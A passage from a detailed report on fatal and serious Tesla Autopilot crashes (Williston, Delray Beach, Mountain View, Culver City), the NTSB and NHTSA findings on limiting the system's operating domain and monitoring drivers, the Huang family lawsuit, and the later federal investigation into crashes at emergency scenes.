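In a statement attached to the report, NTSB board member Christopher Hart objected to the last step. He pointed out that the agency had investigated many crashes into slowed or stopped cars on interstates, most of them despite a mile or two of warning signs. A Tesla stopping in a fast lane would give following drivers no such warning. Hart left open whether that was worse than letting the car continue with an unresponsive driver, but he questioned whether makers should sell a system with no "graceful exit" when something goes wrong.

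The NTSB called the restrictions that the car applied automatically "hard constraints". These included the torque check, the seat-belt requirement and the caps on cruising speed. It called Tesla's written instructions "soft constraints". Only the soft constraints covered the type of road, the weather, and the presence of cyclists and pedestrians.

### A "preferred" road with driveways

The driver took State Road 24 out of Cedar Key, then turned onto US-27A. Neither road was limited-access, but Tesla's written and automatic limits applied to them differently.

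| | State Road 24 | US-27A at the crash site |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Two lanes, no central divider | Four lanes, median about 60 feet wide |
| Manual: "highways and limited-access roads" | Arguable | Appears to include it |
| Manual: highways with access limited by ramps | Excludes it | Excludes it |
| Tesla's description to NHTSA: central divider and clear markings | Excludes it | Includes it |
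| Class in the software | "Non-preferred" | "Preferred" |
| Highest cruising speed allowed | 65 mph | 90 mph |
| Autosteer available | Yes | Yes |

Tesla used the word "highways" inconsistently in the manual. On one page it wrote that Autosteer was for "highways and limited-access roads", which suggests that a highway need not be limited-access. On the next page it restricted the feature to freeways and highways with entry and exit ramps. A driver who had read only the first page could reasonably have thought that US Highway 27A qualified. Hart considered the warning ambiguous for this reason. He also doubted that many people read the manual except to find out how to reset the clock for daylight saving time.

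The software's road classification was a poor guide to the danger at Williston. It treated State Road 24 as non-preferred because the road had no central divider. A divider separates oncoming traffic but does not stop vehicles from turning across the road through gaps in the median. The software gave its highest speed cap to US-27A, where vehicles could cross at junctions, business entrances and private driveways, although the car's braking could not handle crossing traffic. Florida's transport department counted 84 crashes in five years on the ten miles around the site, four of them fatal.

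The driver turned on Autosteer for the last time about 6.7 miles before the crash, near a junction in the town of Bronson where US-27A is undivided. The median begins about a mile further east, so part of this last stretch did not meet even the looser requirement of a central divider. Requiring a divider would still have allowed Autosteer where the driver died, but limiting it to roads with ramps would have kept it off along both highways.

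### How two agencies reached different conclusions

NHTSA opened investigation PE16-007, covering 43,781 Teslas, on 28 June 2016 and closed it on 19 January 2017 without identifying a defect. Eight months later the NTSB named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor in the Williston crash. The agencies largely agreed on the facts, with both finding that Autopilot was active, that the automatic brakes were not designed for crossing vehicles, and that drivers could engage the system on any type of road. They reached different conclusions mainly because they have different legal duties.

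NHTSA can order a recall only for a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It examined whether Tesla's systems worked as designed and how they compared with those of other makers, and found that the brakes matched the state of the art. It also found that most of the Tesla crashes it reviewed had developed in less than three or four seconds, leaving little time for anyone to react. It described distraction lasting more than seven seconds, as at Williston, as "uncommon, but foreseeable". It acknowledged that makers must design for inattentive drivers, but judged that Tesla had done enough through its warnings and a new lockout for drivers who ignored them. It also cited a fall of almost 40% in the crash rate after Tesla installed Autosteer.

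The NTSB determines why an accident happened and recommends ways to prevent another. It does not assign blame and cannot compel a carmaker to act, and by law its reports cannot be used as evidence in suits for damages. It did not need to show that Autopilot was worse than rival systems. It found that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also found that Autopilot's operational design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. A system can work as designed and still allow this, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

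NHTSA could still have gone further, because its remit includes foreseeable misuse. In its 2020 report on a later Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, the NTSB criticised NHTSA's 2017 investigation. It said NHTSA had described the torque check without testing whether it kept drivers attentive, reviewed Tesla's precautions without measuring how many drivers misused the system, and noted which roads the system was intended for without analysing the risk of continued use elsewhere. NHTSA could have answered much of this with Tesla's stored driving data.

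The criticism is persuasive, partly because NHTSA had raised the issue itself. In its 2017 report, the agency said that designers of Level 2 systems should consider restricting availability or performance on roads outside the intended environment. It noted that Autopilot did not prevent use on any type of road, but did not assess whether Autopilot should have done so. However, the agency stated that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

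In September 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo to build in safeguards that limit automated control systems "to those conditions for which they were designed" (H-17-41), which is called domain enforcement. It also asked them to find a better way to sense whether the driver is engaged, and to warn when engagement is lacking (H-17-42). It asked NHTSA to develop a method of verifying that carmakers had put such limits in place (H-17-38). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, had already told NHTSA in 2016 that these systems should "self-enforce" their domains instead of relying on users.

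The NTSB also considered remedies unrelated to Autopilot. It thought side guards on the trailer probably would not have saved the driver, because tests of such guards typically use a speed of 35 mph, less than half the Tesla's. It saw more promise in radios that broadcast each vehicle's position and speed, so that a car would not have to recognise a truck by sight. It cited a simulation-based estimate that these radios would prevent 19 to 35% of intersection crashes between vehicles on straight crossing paths, if both vehicles had them.

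### What version 8 would have changed

Four months after the crash, Tesla released version 8, which changed the hands-off intervals on preferred roads. Above 45 mph, the first warning now came after three minutes behind another vehicle and two minutes on an open road. Between 8 and 45 mph, it came after 10 minutes.

The Williston driver received seven warnings, so if he had driven the same way under version 8, the new lockout after three warnings would probably have disabled Autosteer well before the last one. But a driver who knows about the lockout can avoid it by nudging the wheel a little more often, which satisfies the torque check even if he isn't watching the road.

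The shorter interval would probably have made no difference in the final approach. The car had detected no vehicle ahead for more than a minute and a half, so the two-minute interval would have applied. Tesla counted use of the cruise-control stalk as a sign of engagement, and the driver had adjusted his speed 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact. If that restarted the timer, the first message would have appeared about nine seconds after he hit the truck.

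### Delray Beach, 1 March 2019

The driver killed at Delray Beach was a 50-year-old man on his way to work along a road he used every day. He had owned his 2018 Model 3 for about three months. At 6:17 a.m., just before first light, he was heading south on US Highway 441 at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. A truck leaving a farm slowed at a stop sign but did not stop, and pulled out across the southbound lanes at about 11 mph. The Tesla struck the trailer just behind its midpoint, lost its roof as it passed underneath, and coasted for another 1,680 feet.

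The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) gives the sequence:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 12.3 seconds | The driver turned on adaptive cruise control at 69 mph |
| 9.9 seconds | He turned on Autosteer |
| 7.7 seconds | The car stopped detecting torque on the wheel |
| About 4 seconds | Another car passed in front of the truck, which then began to cross |
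| 0 | The Tesla hit the trailer without braking or swerving |

Tesla had shortened the hands-off intervals again by then. They now fell steadily from 60 seconds at 25 mph to 10 seconds at 90 mph. At 69 mph the first warning was due after about 25 seconds, during which a car travels nearly half a mile. This driver had used Autosteer for less than half that time when he died, so even the United Nations limit of 15 seconds would have been too long to produce a warning. A camera watching his eyes might have warned him sooner if he was looking away. Domain enforcement would have prevented Autosteer from engaging on that road, whether or not he was paying attention.

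The evidence that automation made the driver inattentive is weaker for Delray Beach than for Williston. The NTSB wrote that the missing torque indicated disengagement, "likely due to overreliance on the Autopilot system", but it had already judged torque a poor measure of attention. Ten seconds is a short time to become complacent, though he may have formed the habit on earlier drives. His phone records show no call or text at the time, and his wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car. The stronger evidence of inattention is that he neither braked nor swerved.

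He also had less time than the Williston driver. With the same assumed reaction time and braking, a car travelling at 69 mph needs about 380 feet to stop, so its driver must notice the hazard at least 3.7 seconds before impact. The truck began to cross only about four seconds before impact. Slowing without stopping might also have been enough, since the trailer was moving out of the way. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action. Domain enforcement would have left the driver steering and made him more likely to be watching, but it could not have guaranteed that he would avoid the truck.

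Like US-27A, US-441 was outside Autopilot's intended domain. In a five-mile stretch around the crash site, 34 roads and private driveways joined the highway, and vehicles could cross the median at 17 points. Security officers at the farm estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles used its entrance every day.

### A different camera system and the same kind of crash

The Model S at Williston had one forward camera and Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip. The Model 3 at Delray Beach had eight cameras, three of them facing forward, and Tesla's own vision system. Tesla told the NTSB that this system "did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat", and that the camera and radar data never matched on an object. Tesla also said it had not designed the collision warning and emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. In 2016, Mobileye had said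 much the same about automatic emergency braking.

The second crash shows that this kind of accident could happen without Mobileye's technology, but the technology may still have contributed to the first. The EyeQ3 chip did not recognise the side of a trailer, and one that did might have helped the car to brake if the radar data had confirmed the obstacle. The two crashes are not enough to show which company's vision system was better, because nobody counted the crossing trucks that either system detected.

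Tesla's main design choices stayed the same between the crashes, although several other conditions changed, including the light, the length of time Autosteer had been on and the hands-off interval. Emergency braking still required the camera and the radar to agree, the car still used steering torque to gauge the driver's attention, and Autosteer still worked on any road with adequate lane markings. Tesla made these choices, not its supplier, so the repetition weakens any account of Williston that puts most of the responsibility on Mobileye. It fits better with Mobileye's complaint that Tesla was using a driver-assistance system too permissively.

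The NTSB's findings also became more direct. In 2017 it wrote that Autopilot's design let the driver use it against Tesla's guidance. In 2020 its list of contributing factors included Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to its intended conditions and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check for such limits. IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* noted that it was unusual for the board to blame another federal agency.

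### Tesla's case that the driver sets the domain

Tesla objected to domain enforcement during the Mountain View investigation, telling the NTSB that "operational design domain limits are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems" because the driver determines where conditions are acceptable. It said that drivers could use Autopilot safely on divided and undivided roads if they remained attentive and ready to take control.

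The SAE standard *J3016* gives Tesla some support, because it leaves the decision to switch on a Level 2 feature to the driver and does not require the manufacturer to prevent a bad decision. Tesla could also argue that a rule based on road type would take the feature away from careful drivers on quiet roads.

But the standard also gives every Level 2 feature an operational design domain, which the maker sets. Tesla had set one in its manual and in its description to NHTSA. Its statement that drivers could use Autopilot safely on undivided roads is hard to reconcile with either description. The standard supports Tesla on whether it must enforce these limits, but not on whether they exist.

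In the Williston report, published before the Mountain View crash, the NTSB argued that an operating domain matters as much at Level 2 as at higher levels, since Level 2 systems have more limitations. In the Mountain View report, it replied to Tesla that current cars can determine what type of road they are on, so Tesla was choosing to allow use outside the domain. The company relied on drivers to be attentive at all times and to know enough to judge where the system would work. The NTSB wrote that because misuse was foreseeable, Tesla had created a system "designed to fail".

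That phrase is harsh, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Almost any driver-assistance system is safe if the driver catches its mistakes, so this does little to show that a particular system is safe. The important questions are how often drivers miss those mistakes and on which roads a miss is most likely to kill someone. Tesla was in the best position to find out, but when the NTSB asked for any studies of how drivers behaved with Autopilot on, Tesla's lawyers replied, "we don't have any data analysis on user habits."

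### What became of the recommendations

All the carmakers except Tesla answered the NTSB's recommendations, describing what they were doing or planned to do. The NTSB classified their responses as acceptable but kept the recommendations open, so the classification does not mean that these companies had already restricted their systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla sent no official response, though it gave investigators a diagram of its revised warning times. The diagram was relevant to H-17-42 but not to the roads on which Autosteer would engage.

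NHTSA declined to act on H-17-38. It told the NTSB it had "no current plans" to develop a method of checking for domain limits, and that it would use its enforcement powers if it found a defect trend. The NTSB classified this response as unacceptable in August 2018, seven months before the Delray Beach crash. It later argued that the crash might not have happened if NHTSA had taken up the recommendation after Williston. An effective limit on road type would have prevented the use of Autosteer on US-441, so this is plausible if NHTSA could have made Tesla adopt such a limit in time.

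| Recommendation | Addressed to | Request | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-41 | Six carmakers | Prevent use outside the intended conditions | Tesla: open, unacceptable response (2020). Others: open, acceptable response (2020) |
| H-17-42 | The same six | Sense the driver's engagement more effectively | The same as for H-17-41 |
| H-17-38 | NHTSA | Develop a way to verify that makers limit use | Open, unacceptable response (2020) |
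| H-17-43 | Two carmakers' associations | Tell members why such limits matter | Closed (2024) |

In February 2020, the NTSB changed Tesla's status on both recommendations from "await response" to "unacceptable response". It also asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limitations and potential for misuse posed an unreasonable risk. NHTSA opened a new investigation in 2021 and upgraded it in June 2022 to test vehicles and examine more crashes, according to the agency's closing summary.

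In October 2021 NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to Elon Musk that she was "deeply concerned" at Tesla's "inaction", according to IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over 'Inaction' on Safety Upgrades* (2021). Four years after the recommendations, Tesla had still not officially responded. BloombergQuint's *Tesla criticized for not responding to accident investigators* reported, however, that Tesla had begun that year to use in-car cameras to monitor inattention. This was a step towards meeting H-17-42, but it did not restrict the roads on which drivers could engage the system.

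The NTSB's summary web page, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, still lists H-17-41, H-17-42 and H-17-38, and shows the 2024 closing date beside H-17-43. In March 2026, at a meeting on two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free system, Homendy said that the sequence at Delray Beach "closely resembles" the one at Williston, and that federal oversight of partial automation remained insufficient. The NTSB again called for stronger federal guidelines and for performance standards for these systems' safety features.

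## Mountain View 2018: a car steered into a barrier on a motorway

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, died in a crash on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. His 2017 Model X, with Autopilot on, steered out of its lane at an exit, sped up and hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph. A rule limiting Autosteer to roads with ramps would have kept it off the Florida highways where the two drivers died, but not off this part of US-101, which is a limited-access road.

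### A left-hand exit with a worn line

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes the site. The far-left southbound lane leaves US-101 for State Route 85. Huang was one lane to the right, in a carpool lane that stays on US-101. A paved wedge, called a gore, opens up between the two lanes. It is 630 feet long and about 17.5 feet wide where it meets the barrier.

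The line on Huang's left became a broken exit marking 1,540 feet before the barrier and a solid line at 940 feet. At 630 feet it split in two, with one branch along each side of the gore. The right-hand branch was the left edge of Huang's lane, and traffic had worn it faint along the first half of the gore. The left-hand branch, which marked the edge of the exit lane, was easier to see. No markings showed that the pavement between the two branches was off-limits.

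### The last ten seconds

The car's log held one reading a second. The NTSB calculated the distances from the recorded speeds, so they are approximate.

| Time before impact | Distance to barrier | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 seconds | 938 feet | 65.7 mph | The Tesla follows a car 84 feet ahead |
| 6.9 seconds | 654 feet | 64.2 mph | It nears the point where the line splits |
| 5.9 seconds | 560 feet | 64.1 mph | Autosteer turns the steering wheel 5.6 degrees left; the car detects no hands from about this point on |
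| 3.9 seconds | 375 feet | 61.9 mph | The Tesla is roughly centred in the gore, detects no vehicle ahead and begins to accelerate |
| 1.9 seconds | 190 feet | 65.3 mph | It is still accelerating |
| 0 | 0 | 70.8 mph | It hits the barrier; Huang has neither braked nor steered |

The turn was gentle, with a logged sideways acceleration of 0.12 g. After one second, that gives a car a sideways speed of about four feet per second, much as in an ordinary lane change. A driver looking elsewhere could easily have missed it. With the reaction time and braking assumed for the Florida crashes, a driver who noticed the error as late as 3.3 seconds before impact could still have stopped short of the barrier, and steering back would have been easier.

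Huang had set the cruise control to 75 mph, but the car in front had kept the Tesla below that speed. Once the Tesla was in the gore, that car was no longer in its path, so the Tesla sped up. The extra 9 mph raised the energy of the impact by about 31%.

A crash cushion, which telescopes to slow a car gradually, normally protected the end of the barrier. A Toyota Prius had crushed it 11 days earlier at more than 75 mph, and the Prius driver survived. The California Highway Patrol failed to report the damage. Caltrans, the state highway department, discovered it on 20 March and replaced the cushion on 26 March, three days after Huang died. The NTSB concluded that he would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

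### How the software came to follow the wrong line

The NTSB could not determine exactly why Autosteer turned left. Tesla's engineers thought the software had briefly lost its estimate of the lane lines, picked up a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both.

By the time the car was 375 feet from the barrier, the software was probably treating the gore as the lane. The NTSB placed the car in the middle of the gore at that point, about 9.5 feet left of the true lane centre. If the gore widened evenly, it was about seven feet wide there. Had the software kept the correct right-hand line of Huang's 12-foot lane and taken the far side of the gore as the left-hand line, the apparent lane would have been 19 feet wide, with its centre only 3.5 feet too far left. The faint line became clearer in the second half of the gore, which would have reinforced the mistake, and for the last 200 feet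 the gore was at least as wide as a normal lane.

Other owners recorded similar behaviour. BGR's *New Video Shows Tesla's Autopilot Failing At The Site Of Fatal Crash* describes a video in which a Tesla at the same exit treated the right-hand line of the off-ramp as the left-hand line of its own lane. King's *Tesla Model X repeats Autopilot error at fatal crash site* reports that Fred Barez, an engineering professor at San Jose State University, filmed his Model X swerving there too. Another owner told Ars Technica that his car behaved as if the space before a divider were an empty lane. TechSpot's *Tesla Autopilot is steering towards lane dividers again* reported that an update fixed the fault, but that it returned months later and needed another update. These accounts don't establish how common the fault was, but they make it unlikely that Huang's car had a unique defect.

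Autosteer also used the vehicle directly ahead as a guide. Dashcam footage shows that the car in front of Huang stayed in the carpool lane, so following it would have kept the Tesla out of the gore. The low sun was six degrees to the left of the camera's line of sight. Investigators who drove the route a few days later saw only minor glare but could not determine its effect on the camera.

On 14 March, before the crash, Tesla released a software version intended to recognise faded markings better. It tried 13 times to send this to Huang's car, but every attempt failed because of a poor connection. The NTSB could not say whether the new version would have prevented the crash.

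### Why the car did not brake

Tesla had designed the collision warning and emergency braking to detect slow or stopped vehicles in the lane ahead, not barriers. NHTSA's tests of such systems used only vehicle-shaped targets, at speeds up to 45 mph. A crushed cushion in front of a concrete wall does not look like the back of a car, and on radar it resembles any other fixed object beside the road. Tesla's manual warned that above 50 mph the cruise control might not brake for a stationary object, particularly when the vehicle in front had just moved out of the way. At Mountain View the Tesla moved out from behind the vehicle in front, which had the same effect.

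In June 2018 Tesla added a function that used the camera alone to detect where the open road ended. It could warn the driver and brake hard up to 2.5 seconds before a collision. Based on the log's figures, braking at 0.7 g from that point would have stopped Huang's car about 50 feet short of the barrier. But that assumes the camera recognised the obstacle at the earliest possible moment, and Tesla said the function was mainly for warning drivers and making impacts less severe.

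### Earlier swerves at the same exit

Huang knew about the problem. Four days before he died, he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The NTSB found two matching events in the car's log, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times the car detected his hands on the wheel, and he steered back to the right within two seconds.

There may have been more incidents. The Washington Post's *In 2018 crash, Tesla's Autopilot just followed the lane lines* (2024) reports that the family's lawyers, citing internal Tesla data, told a court the car had swerved near that spot 11 times in the months before the crash. It corrected itself seven times, and Huang had to intervene the other four. He had owned the car since November, so he could have commuted in it on about 100 mornings at most. That would mean he had to intervene at this exit on roughly one commute in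 25.

He complained to family and friends about the car's steering at the exit. In early March he took the car to a Tesla service centre for a damaged door and a navigation fault that stopped the cruise control from working. The NTSB mentions no complaint about the steering in its account of the service records.

On the day of the crash, a strategy game was running in the foreground on his phone. The phone had used about 204 kilobytes of data a minute in the 11.5 minutes before the crash, which is typical of online play. Its logs also showed the game in use during his commute on each of the four previous days. The NTSB concluded that the game had most likely distracted him, though it could not tell from the data whether he was holding the phone. His wife said that he loved such games but never played them while driving.

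Tesla argued that Huang should have been watching because he knew about the fault. That is a reasonable judgement of his conduct, but the crash also shows the limits of relying on the driver. Huang missed the hazard once, even though he was experienced with Autopilot and had corrected for this same hazard several times before.

The steering-wheel check could not have caught the lapse, because the fatal error took six seconds and the car allowed three minutes without hands on the wheel while following another car at that speed. The car detected Huang's hands for about two-thirds of the time Autopilot was on, compared with 1% at Williston, so by this measure he was a fairly attentive driver. In a statement on 30 March 2018, quoted in BGR's *New Video Shows A Tesla In Autopilot Mode Almost Crash*, Tesla said that he had received several visual warnings and one audible warning earlier in the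 drive. The NTSB found that he had received none in the last 15 minutes.

### The right kind of road, the wrong lane markings

Before using Autosteer, Huang had to accept an on-screen notice saying that the feature was designed for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic. It told drivers not to use Autosteer where markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". US-101 met every condition about the type of road, so domain enforcement that checked only road type would have allowed Autopilot there. A careful driver who had read the manual would also have considered the road suitable.

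The problem was the lane markings, where one line was faint for about 315 feet, a distance Huang's car would cover in less than three and a half seconds. A driver can decide not to use Autosteer on a country road, but can hardly be expected to switch it off and on again for a few seconds of worn paint. Tesla's position that the driver decides where the system is acceptable to use works poorly for conditions this brief.

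A finer definition of the domain would have to cover several things, and the car could have checked some of them in 2018.

| Condition | At the crash site | Could the car have checked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Divided road with ramps | Met | Yes, from a map |
| Clear lane lines | Not met for about 315 feet | Partly, with the camera, but only on arrival |
| No lane splits or exits | Not met | Yes, in advance, from a map |
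| No roadworks | Unclear: cones and a fallen barricade in the gore, but open lanes | Partly; the software already took account of construction zones |
| No bright light in the camera | Low sun, minor glare | Partly, from the image or the sun's position |

Software can detect a line clearly and still be wrong about which lane it belongs to, so a check on line quality can miss the error. In the Tampa recordings, a car moved over at a merge while detecting both lines with high confidence. Checking the width of the lane might have worked better at Mountain View. At 375 feet from the barrier, the lane plus the gore was about 19 feet wide and the gore alone about seven. Neither matched the real lanes on this road, which were between 11.5 and 12.9 feet wide. But real lanes also widen at merges and narrow at roadworks, so a strict width check would produce many false alarms.

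Such a check also comes late. If the car detects that it has lost the lane only at the faded line, switching off the steering leaves an inattentive driver in a car that nobody is steering. Tesla's new software in June 2018 instead alerted the driver immediately if it detected an unusual lane line while the driver's hands were off the wheel, or if it found no valid lane and had no vehicle to follow. The Washington Post noted that the updates did not make Autosteer switch itself off.

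A map would allow earlier warnings, because exits rarely move. At 65 mph, a warning half a mile before a left-hand exit would give the driver 28 seconds' notice. The car could also ask for hands on the wheel, check for a response, and compare the lines its cameras detected with the number of lanes on the map. Turning Autosteer off at every exit would be cruder, and on an urban motorway drivers would have to take over so often that many might stop using the feature or ignore the prompts. Tesla could have begun with the worst exits, such as this one, which human drivers evidently found confusing too. Vehicles had damaged its crash cushion at least 12 times since 2006, and Caltrans had repaired it more than twice as often as any other left-exit cushion in the district.

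Tesla's cars already used some location data. The manual warned that the cruise control might slow down near exits because of limitations in satellite positioning, and in 2016 Musk told reporters that the car could navigate by satellite "for a few seconds" where markings disappeared. But when the family's lawyers asked Tesla engineer Akshay Phatak in 2023 whether Autopilot used maps to check that a road was suitable, he answered, "It's not map based". He argued that Tesla was already restricting Autopilot, since it worked only where there were painted lane lines. The Mountain View crash is a strong argument against using lane lines to define where Autopilot can operate, because the car followed a painted line into the gore.

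### The NTSB's findings and its criticism of NHTSA

The NTSB gave two probable causes: Autopilot steered into the gore because of its limitations, and Huang did not respond because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on the system. It listed Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring as a contributing factor. Unlike in the Delray Beach case, it did not cite a failure to restrict Autopilot to its intended conditions as a cause or contributing factor, although it discussed the faded lines and exit ramps under that heading. This was sensible, since the usual form of restriction would not have prevented the crash.

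Besides faulting NHTSA's 2017 investigation, the board called the agency's approach to automated vehicles "misguided" because it relied on waiting for problems to occur. The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, preferred voluntary guidance to regulations, which it feared could stifle innovation. All five board members signed a statement by Jennifer Homendy, who pointed out that people have often died by the time a recall begins.

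The NTSB's best evidence was NHTSA's own 2016 enforcement guidance. Under it, a system that lets drivers give up control may pose an unreasonable safety risk if it doesn't adequately account for foreseeable inattention. The guidance also calls for a forward-looking analysis, so that the agency can act before anyone is seriously hurt. NHTSA therefore had grounds to examine Autopilot without waiting for more crashes.

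NHTSA's plan to act on defect trends also required data. In 2017 the NTSB had asked NHTSA to make carmakers report crashes and miles driven with automation on, but NHTSA preferred voluntary standards. Most crash recorders did not store whether such a system was active, so investigators at Mountain View had to use Tesla's own log. Huang's repeated corrections at one exit are the kind of early sign a regulator would want to know about, but NHTSA had no routine way to find them.

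The board asked NHTSA to include roadside hardware and crossing vehicles in its collision avoidance tests. It also asked the agency to work with SAE International on standards for driver monitoring, and then require new Level 2 cars to meet them. These measures are more relevant to a crash like Huang's than a check on the type of road, since they could help wherever the steering goes wrong.

### The family's lawsuit

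Huang's family sued Tesla in a California court on 26 April 2019. Their lawyer accused the company of "beta testing its Autopilot software on live drivers", according to Fortune's *Tesla sued over fatal crash blamed on alleged Autopilot malfunction* (2019). The family also argued that Tesla and Musk had exaggerated what the technology could do, leading owners to believe they did not have to stay alert.

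Before the trial, Tesla witnesses testified that, at the time of the crash, the company had never studied how quickly and effectively drivers could take over if Autopilot steered towards an obstacle (Carrier Management, 2024). When asked how Tesla had tested whether the steering-wheel check kept drivers attentive, Phatak said the company had tried it on employees.

Tesla settled for an undisclosed sum in April 2024, just before the trial was due to start. It denied liability and blamed Huang for playing a game, which his family disputed. Tesla also said in its filing that Autopilot was particularly unlikely to work as intended where markings were worn or lanes branched off (Mountain View Voice, *Tesla settles lawsuit over 2018 Mountain View crash that killed Apple engineer*, 2024). Tesla offered this as evidence that it had warned drivers, but the description also closely matches the exit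 where Huang died.

The family's case against the state went to a jury in May. The Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Special Verdict Form* (2024) appears to show that jurors answered "no" when asked whether Caltrans had known about the dangerous condition for long enough to protect against it. That answer ended their deliberations, so they never reached a later question about whether the Model X had performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse.

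## Stopped emergency vehicles, the federal investigation and the 2023 recall

Two months before the Mountain View crash, a Tesla on Autopilot ran into a fire engine parked on a motorway near Los Angeles. Similar crashes over the next three years led NHTSA to reopen the question, closed in 2017, of whether Tesla did enough to keep drivers attentive. The new investigation ended in a recall of two million cars, but drivers could still use Autosteer on roads with crossing traffic.

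### A fire engine in the carpool lane

At 8:40 a.m. on 22 January 2018, a 2014 Model S with the original Mobileye hardware was heading south on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. A fire engine stood diagonally across the carpool lane, its emergency lights flashing, while crews dealt with a collision on the other side of the motorway. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) bases its account of the crash largely on the car's log.

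The Tesla was doing about 21 mph behind a large SUV or pickup truck. Three to four seconds before the impact, that vehicle moved right to go around the fire engine. The Tesla's cruise control, which the driver had set to 80 mph, no longer detected anything ahead and accelerated the car. The car detected a stationary object and sounded a warning only 0.49 seconds before the impact. It hit the fire engine at 31 mph without braking. The extra 10 mph more than doubled the energy of the collision, though the driver reported no injuries.

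An attentive driver could have stopped in time. The car covered roughly 115 feet in its last three seconds. With the reaction time and braking assumed for the earlier crashes, stopping would have taken about 85 feet, even allowing for the car's acceleration while the driver reacted.

The driver, a 47-year-old man on his way to work, said he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel. He saw the vehicle ahead change lanes but never saw the fire engine. A witness thought the driver was looking down at a phone. His phone records show no calls or texts in the minutes before the crash, but cannot show whether he was using an app. The car detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of the 29 minutes that Autopilot was on, or about 4.5% of the time, and not at all in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. In slow traffic, the software still waited 10 minutes before giving a warning.

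He had chosen the Tesla for its Autopilot but had not read the manual. He particularly liked using Autopilot in carpool lanes because other cars do not usually change lanes there. This made sense for avoiding steering problems, but it did not protect him from a stopped vehicle hidden behind a moving one.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, to the system's design, which let him disengage from driving, and to his use of it in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. Tesla replied that its data showed drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance", as Fortune (2019) reported. Even if that were true on average, it would not explain why the car sped up towards a fire engine.

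### Why the sensors discounted stationary objects

Radar has the same difficulty with a parked vehicle as with a crossing truck. Software calculates an object's speed along the road by subtracting the closing speed from the car's own speed. When a car doing 21 mph closes on a pickup at 6 mph, the software calculates a speed of 15 mph, so the object is almost certainly a vehicle. When the same car closes on something at 21 mph, the object is stationary and could be a fire engine, a bridge, an overhead sign, a barrier or a metal plate in the road.

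To tell these apart, the radar would need to locate the object precisely, which automotive radars of the time did poorly, especially in height. If a radar can't separate objects less than four degrees apart, its uncertainty at 100 metres is about seven metres, or nearly two lanes.

Treating every stationary reflection as an obstacle would cause constant false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car passes five fixed objects a mile and meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once every 1,000 miles. If the software misclassifies one fixed object in 1,000 as an obstacle, the car will brake needlessly five times for each stopped vehicle it meets. A needless stop at motorway speed can cause a rear-end collision.

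Engineers therefore designed the software to discount stationary objects detected by radar until the camera confirmed them. Tesla told the NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent recognition. A fire engine parked at an angle looks quite different from the back of a car. The camera also had little time to recognise the fire engine, because the vehicle ahead had blocked the view until it moved out of the way. Engineers call this a cut-out scenario. The Tesla could have responded more easily if the vehicle ahead had braked to a stop instead, because the system was already tracking that vehicle as a moving target.

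The manual warned about cut-outs especially at speeds above 50 mph, so a driver going 21 mph could easily conclude that they were a problem for faster traffic.

Other makers' cars had the same difficulty. Euro NCAP tested cars from ten brands in cut-outs and other approaches to stationary vehicles, and several performed inadequately. After a crash in the United States, NHTSA investigators concluded that a Volkswagen had been going too fast for its collision warning and braking system to respond to a stationary object.

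Drivers also complained of the opposite error, Teslas slowing down unexpectedly, which NHTSA began investigating in 2022. It closed the investigation, which covered 695,000 vehicles, in July 2026 because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This suggests Tesla had some room to make the cars quicker to brake, although it doesn't show that older radar and camera hardware could have supported that change safely.

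### From 11 crashes to 956

On 13 August 2021 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, covering about 765,000 Teslas. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists 11 crashes since January 2018, starting with one in Culver City, in which Teslas hit one or more vehicles at emergency scenes. The crashes killed one person and injured 17. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked with emergency lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board.

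NHTSA removed one crash from this group, added six and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in June 2022. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (NHTSA, 2022) describes the resulting 16 crashes, which now included collisions with road-maintenance vehicles. Where video was available, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. The collision warning sounded in most of the crashes, but only immediately before impact, and emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact, too late for the driver to take over.

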